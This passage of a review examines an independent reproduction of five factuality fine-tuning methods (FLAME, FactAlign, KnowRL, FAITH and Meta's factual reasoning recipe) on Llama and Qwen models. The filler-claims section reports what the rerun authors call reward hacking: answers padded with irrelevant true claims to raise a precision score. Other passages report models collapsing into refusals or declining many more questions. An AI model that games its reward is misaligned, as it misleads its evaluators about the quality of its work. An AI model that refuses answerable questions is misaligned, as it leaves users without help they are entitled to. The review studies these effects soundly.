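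Amatya and colleagues first rebuilt each method in its original setup, using the developers' code, data and models where these were available. They then applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Here they trained only an adapter, a small set of added parameters, and left the original network unchanged. They gave the resulting models the same four tests. Two use short questions (1,000 from SimpleQA and all 817 from TruthfulQA), and GPT-4o graded the answers. The other two require long answers (495 biographies and responses to 253 AlpacaFact instructions), which VeriScore checked.

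The rerun team did not fully reproduce the results of any of the five methods. KnowRL, for example, collapsed into refusals in four of five runs. The team wrote to all five research groups about differences between their papers and released code, but only the FAITH group had replied when the study appeared. That group supplied missing training data and confirmed that it had lost one configuration file. The latest version of the factual reasoning paper dates from July 2026, so it does not address the rerun.

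### FLAME's cost in helpfulness

In the pilot experiment that led to *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) had a 7B Llama 2 model write biographies with the help of retrieved documents, which raised its FActScore precision from 39.1% to 55.4%. But training the model on these biographies made it less accurate than training it on biographies it had written without retrieval (35.7% against 37.9%). Using DPO to train it to prefer the retrieval-based biographies over its own lowered precision to 23.5%. Precision probably fell because such training teaches a model to state facts it doesn't know.

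FLAME therefore trains on the model's own answers when an instruction calls for facts, and on human answers otherwise. It then applies DPO to pairs of answers, some ranked by how well they follow instructions and others by factual precision. On Llama 2 70B, FLAME raised biography precision by 5.6 points over ordinary training and won 51.2% of AlpacaEval comparisons against the ordinarily trained model. The win rate was 40.8% when Lin and colleagues started from the ordinary supervised model and used only the factuality pairs.

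Amatya and colleagues retrained all four 70B models, which took 547 of the study's roughly 770 GPU hours of training.

| Model | Biography precision, published | Biography precision, rerun | Win rate against ordinary training, published | Win rate, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised stage | 44.7% | 53.9% | 27.1% | 26.1% |
| Ordinary training, both stages | 42.3% | 51.6% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
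| FLAME's supervised stage | 49.5% | 54.6% | 29.1% | 19.3% |
| FLAME, both stages | 47.9% | 54.2% | 51.2% | 37.7% |

The researchers who reran FLAME count its factuality result as reproduced because its biography score was higher than the published one. But ordinary training also scored higher than in the original paper, and FLAME's lead over it was only 2.6 points, less than half the published lead. On AlpacaFact, FLAME led by 2.5 points instead of 7.1. On FAVA, it scored 0.6 points lower than ordinary training, whereas the original paper reported a gain of 6.0.

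The helpfulness result did not reproduce. With 805 prompts, random variation in which prompts were chosen could move a win rate by about 3 points either way, far less than the gap between 37.7% and 51.2%. Answer length doesn't explain the gap either, because the length-controlled win rate was 38.6%.

Amatya and colleagues mention two possible causes, a newer judge and substitutes for reward models that the original team never released. Their own results suggest that neither is likely to be the main cause. The new judge gave the ordinary supervised model almost the same win rate as the old one (26.1% against 27.1%), so it was not much harsher in general, although it might still score FLAME lower for something specific to its responses. The reward models are used only in the DPO stage, and FLAME was already behind before that. If we convert the win rates to odds, as in the previous section,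 FLAME's supervised model would beat the ordinary supervised model about 40% of the time, compared with the 51.2% that Lin and colleagues measured.

A more likely cause is that FLAME's training set in the rerun lacked the examples of judging answers that the original team had included. Ordinary variation between training runs could also matter, since each model was trained only once. The claim that FLAME improves accuracy without reducing helpfulness has failed its only independent test, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. Lin and colleagues themselves wrote that a trade-off might appear when developers use the method in large-scale training.

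### FactAlign depends on general training data

*FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) labels single answers as good or bad instead of comparing pairs. An answer is good if its F1@100 exceeds 0.75, and a sentence is good only if the verifier accepts every claim in it. Training makes good text more likely and bad text less likely. It runs for three rounds, each with newly written answers, and the data include general examples of answers that people or models preferred.

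On Gemma-2B, a small Google model, F1@100 rose from 61.7% to 86.5%. Most of this gain came from longer answers, with the number of claims doubling from 66.8 to 135.1 while precision rose by only 2.2 points. The model's score on MT-Bench, a chat test that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, rose from 4.41 to 5.70. However, the model had no earlier preference training, so the general examples may account for much of this gain. On two models that already had preference training from their developers, MT-Bench scores rose by only 0.05 and 0.06.

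Huang and Chen also tried one round of training on factuality data alone, without the general examples. Factual precision was 65.7%, compared with 78.4% when they included the general examples, and the model often repeated itself.

The rerun on Gemma-2B also left out the general examples, and F1@100 fell by 2.6 points. The drop is consistent with the original team's warning, but the rerun did not test the complete method. Amatya and colleagues found that the released FactAlign version of Llama 3 8B made 6% more supported claims and 19% fewer unsupported ones than its base model. Its F1@100 was 2.7 points higher, compared with a published gain of 7.3 points. Amatya and colleagues did not repeat the MT-Bench test, so the claim about helpfulness still rests on the original paper.

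### The factual reasoning recipe after a tenth of the training

Meta's recipe has been rerun twice, first without the relevance term and then with the full reward. Both reruns used the same base model and supervised examples as the original, but they trained an adapter instead of the whole network, used two or three GPUs instead of 40, and stopped after 400 steps of online training. For the original, Xilun Chen and colleagues report one pass over their prompts with a batch size of 1, which Amatya and colleagues take to mean about 3,706 steps. By that estimate, each rerun covered 11% of the original training. The table shows the first rerun.

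| Test | Precision, published | Precision, rerun | Supported claims, published | Supported claims, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2% → 79.7% | 61.9% → 64.7% | 30.7 → 36.9 | 20.0 → 18.1 |

Precision rose by 1.1 and 2.8 points, roughly a tenth of the published gains, as the team had predicted before running the evaluation. The average reward was 0.704 in the first 80 steps and 0.718 in the last 80, while single batches varied by up to 0.9. Online training had hardly begun to work, so the run gives little evidence about the side effects of training that succeeds. One reason may be that the team copied the original's learning rate of one millionth, although adapters usually need a higher rate than full training does.

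The supervised stage raises a more serious doubt, because the shortage of online steps cannot affect it. In the original paper, this stage alone raised precision by 10.6 points on biographies and 9.9 on AlpacaFact. In the rerun, with the same 3,000 released examples, precision rose by 0.2 points on biographies and fell by 0.2 on AlpacaFact. The adapter may have learned too little from the examples. During online training the model always reasoned in the required format before answering, but in the tests it did so for only 83% of biographies and 60% of AlpacaFact instructions, so many of the tested answers probably lacked the reasoning the recipe depends on.

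Amatya and colleagues found no measurable benefit from adding the relevance term in the second run. The two models received the same grade on about 80% of the short questions, and their long-form scores differed by less than 2 points. Training barely changed the model, so a term with a weight of 0.1 had little chance to make a difference. The training judge preferred the new model's answers to the base model's only about a third of the time. If the judge were neutral, this would suggest that the new model's answers had become worse, but the judge may favor its own answers, and Amatya and colleagues don't report how often the untrained model would win.

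#### The loss on TruthfulQA

The clearest damage appeared on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the published figures.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.6% | 10.8% | 47.6% |
| After the supervised stage | 23.6% | 36.5% | 39.9% |
| After online training | 23.1% | 36.8% | 40.1% |

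The whole loss occurred in the supervised stage, and the factuality reward caused no measurable further loss. More frequent refusals only partly explain it. The trained model's share of correct answers fell by 18.5 points while its share of wrong answers fell by 7.5, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 46.6% to 36.6%. Binary RAR had the opposite effect on PopQA and GPQA, where most of the questions the model declined were ones it would have got wrong. Grading with a second model, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, was more lenient but also showed a large drop, from 46.6% to 29.4%.

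It is unclear whether this loss affects Meta's own model. The supervised examples came from Meta, which suggests that it could. But fewer than 1% of the TruthfulQA answers used the format those examples teach, so the rerun may have only partly trained the model, changing how it answers without teaching it to reason as intended. Xilun Chen and colleagues tested only long answers to fact-seeking prompts, which would not reveal this loss.

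### All five methods on one base model

In the shared comparison, no method was significantly more accurate than the untrained model on either set of short questions, and none raised VeriScore precision significantly.

| Model | SimpleQA, correct | TruthfulQA, correct | Biography, precision | Biography, supported claims | AlpacaFact, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% | 41.6% | 35.1% | 12.0 | 61.8% |
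| FLAME | 3.2% | 42.4% | 33.8% | 10.6 | 62.1% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 43.5% | 34.3% | 11.7 | 59.8% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 40.3% | 28.1% | 11.3 | 58.2% |
| Factual reasoning, full reward | 5.2% | 23.1% | 34.2% | 10.1 | 62.4% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 17.0% | 37.4% | 0.4 | 10.1% |

FAITH has the highest precision on biographies because it writes very little. Its supervised examples are short answers to quiz questions, and its average biography shrank from 274 words to 3. On AlpacaFact, most of its answers contained no checkable claim and were scored as zero precision. Excluding those answers would raise its score from 10.1% to 78.1% and move it from last place to first.

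In Amatya and colleagues' experiments, the stage after supervised training hardly changed any of the models, moving accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points and precision and F1@K on long answers by less than 3 points. They conclude that the choice between online and offline training matters little, because both kinds of method ended up close to the base model. But since the later stage had so little effect, their experiments mostly compare supervised stages and don't show what longer online training would do.

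Other signs also suggest that the methods did not get a full trial. FLAME's central idea is to train a model on its own answers, but in this round the 8B model learned from text written by Llama 2 70B and by people. That is close to the mistake that FLAME's pilot experiment had exposed. When the team scored all answers with all five rewards, adjusted for length, FLAME's answers also scored lower on FLAME's own reward than the untrained model's answers did. This round therefore cannot show how raising that reward affects other abilities.

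The ranking also depends on how one measures factuality. When the team checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points, and the factual reasoning model moved from slightly below the untrained model to significantly above it. Claim extraction is also unstable, as two scoring runs on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. Each method was trained only once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary with a different random seed.

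The reproduction study's evidence on how helpfulness changed consists of the win rate from the FLAME rerun, the training judge's verdicts on the factual reasoning model, and a count of irrelevant claims. The shared tests did not have a judge compare answers.

### How common are filler claims?

Amatya and colleagues counted filler claims by having a language model mark every claim as relevant or irrelevant to the prompt. For the methods that produce long answers, 36% to 46% of the biographies contained at least one supported but irrelevant claim.

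Some of these answers are much like the one about Leon Wildes. Asked about Diego Suarez, a garden designer, the factual reasoning model from the first run wrote that it had no information on him and then explained what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term. Asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple in China and scored 0.84. These answers scored zero for relevance, but a win would have added only 0.1.

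VeriScore gives such claims full credit in the evaluation as well. When the team filtered out claims marked as irrelevant, precision fell for every model.

| Model | Drop on biographies (points) | Drop on AlpacaFact (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 6.8 | 12.7 |
| FLAME | 4.4 | 12.1 |
| FactAlign | 5.9 | 11.4 |
| KnowRL | 4.4 | 11.1 |
| Factual reasoning, full reward | 4.1 | 15.3 |

Amatya and colleagues describe the filler as reward hacking by the factual reasoning model, and they show that its reward rises with the number of filler claims in an answer. This proves that filler can raise the reward, but not that training increased the amount of filler. On biographies, the untrained model lost more precision to the filter than any trained model did, and the factual reasoning model lost the least. The factual reasoning model lost more than the untrained model only on AlpacaFact, where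 the filter removed 25% of its supported claims, compared with 20% for the untrained model. Llama evidently wrote plenty of filler before training, and 400 steps of online training with a flat reward is unlikely to have taught it to write much more.

The filter also removes too many claims. Two authors independently labeled 300 claims without seeing the automatic verdicts. Where they agreed with each other, the language model was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. The drops in the table are therefore upper bounds. If the same error rate applied to all removed claims, the true drops would be roughly half as large. They might be smaller still, because the labelers were told to choose "irrelevant" whenever they were unsure.

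After filtering, the factual reasoning model had a small but significant lead over the untrained model on biographies, with an F1@K of 0.342 against 0.325. This is the only sign of a real improvement in the shared comparison, and the lead is no longer significant if K rises from 20 to 23.

### Two rewards rerun on five models

*Only Say What You Know*, from Peking University and Microsoft Research Asia, proposes a supervised method in which a model marks each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and builds its answer from the reliable steps. For comparison, the team also trained five models online with a VeriScore reward and with Binary RAR. Its VeriScore reward combines precision with terms for detail and relevance, so it is closer to Meta's recipe than the version that Tong Chen and colleagues used as a baseline.

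The main results are F1 scores, and the appendix lists precision and recall separately. All figures are percentages averaged over five sets of prompts.

| Model and reward | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 55.1 | 75.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 55.5 | 73.4 | 59.9 |
| Binary RAR | 54.9 | 73.2 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 60.2 | 79.4 | 65.6 |
| VeriScore | 60.3 | 78.0 | 65.2 |
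| Binary RAR | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, before | 62.7 | 79.9 | 67.5 |
| VeriScore | 64.9 | 81.1 | 69.2 |
| Binary RAR | 63.8 | 80.7 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before | 56.4 | 63.2 | 55.8 |
| VeriScore | 54.4 | 73.5 | 59.5 |
| Binary RAR | 54.6 | 74.8 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 62.9 | 67.7 | 61.5 |
| VeriScore | 63.0 | 80.6 | 68.0 |
| Binary RAR | 62.6 | 81.0 | 68.1 |

Both rewards raised Llama-3.1-8B's F1, but the whole gain came from recall, while precision stayed near 63%. The model stated more correct facts at about the same error rate, so it also stated more false ones. F1 can mislead in the other direction too. If precision rises from 60% to 75% while recall falls from 80% to 60%, F1 drops slightly (from 69% to 67%), even though the hallucination rate has fallen by 15 points.

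The rise in recall on the Llama models may not come from the rewards. Binary RAR gives no reward for additional claims, yet it raised recall as much as a reward with an explicit bonus for detail, so something common to both runs seems a more likely cause. The Llama models do not reason before answering by default, so the team first trained them to do so with a supervised "cold start". If the "before" scores come from the models without this step, the cold start could account for much of the gain.

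On Qwen3-8B the results contradict those of Tong Chen and colleagues outright. Both teams tested this model on biographies.

| Reward | Biography precision, Tong Chen and colleagues | Biography precision, May 2026 rerun |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8% | 30.7% |
| VeriScore | 48.3% | 29.7% |
| Binary RAR | 54.2% | 29.6% |

The two teams used different models to check the claims, which could explain different starting points but is unlikely to explain a gain of 30 points in one study and a loss of 1 in the other. The choice of F1 as the main measure doesn't explain the difference either. In the original experiment, biographies went from 8.8 supported claims out of 30.0 to 8.6 out of 13.6, which would raise F1 from about 44% to 73% with a target of ten supported claims.

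The rerun's training may have been too weak. The paper's appendix gives the reward formulas but no learning rate, KL strength or number of steps for these two baselines, and the team planned to release its code only after the paper was accepted. Researchers also have more reason to tune their own method than competing ones. The team's own method raised Qwen3-8B's precision from 60.2% to 70.8% in the same tests, while recall fell from 79.4% to 73.1%, so the tests could detect an improvement. Without the missing settings, nobody can tell whether Binary RAR is hard to reproduce or these runs barely trained the model.

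Tong Chen and colleagues, a separate team, partially reran Meta's approach as a baseline and had more success. Meta, using Llama, and Chen's team, using Qwen3, have thus both observed the benefit and the drawback of rewarding precision alone. No second team has yet confirmed that adding a relevance term removes the drawback, as it did in Meta's experiments.
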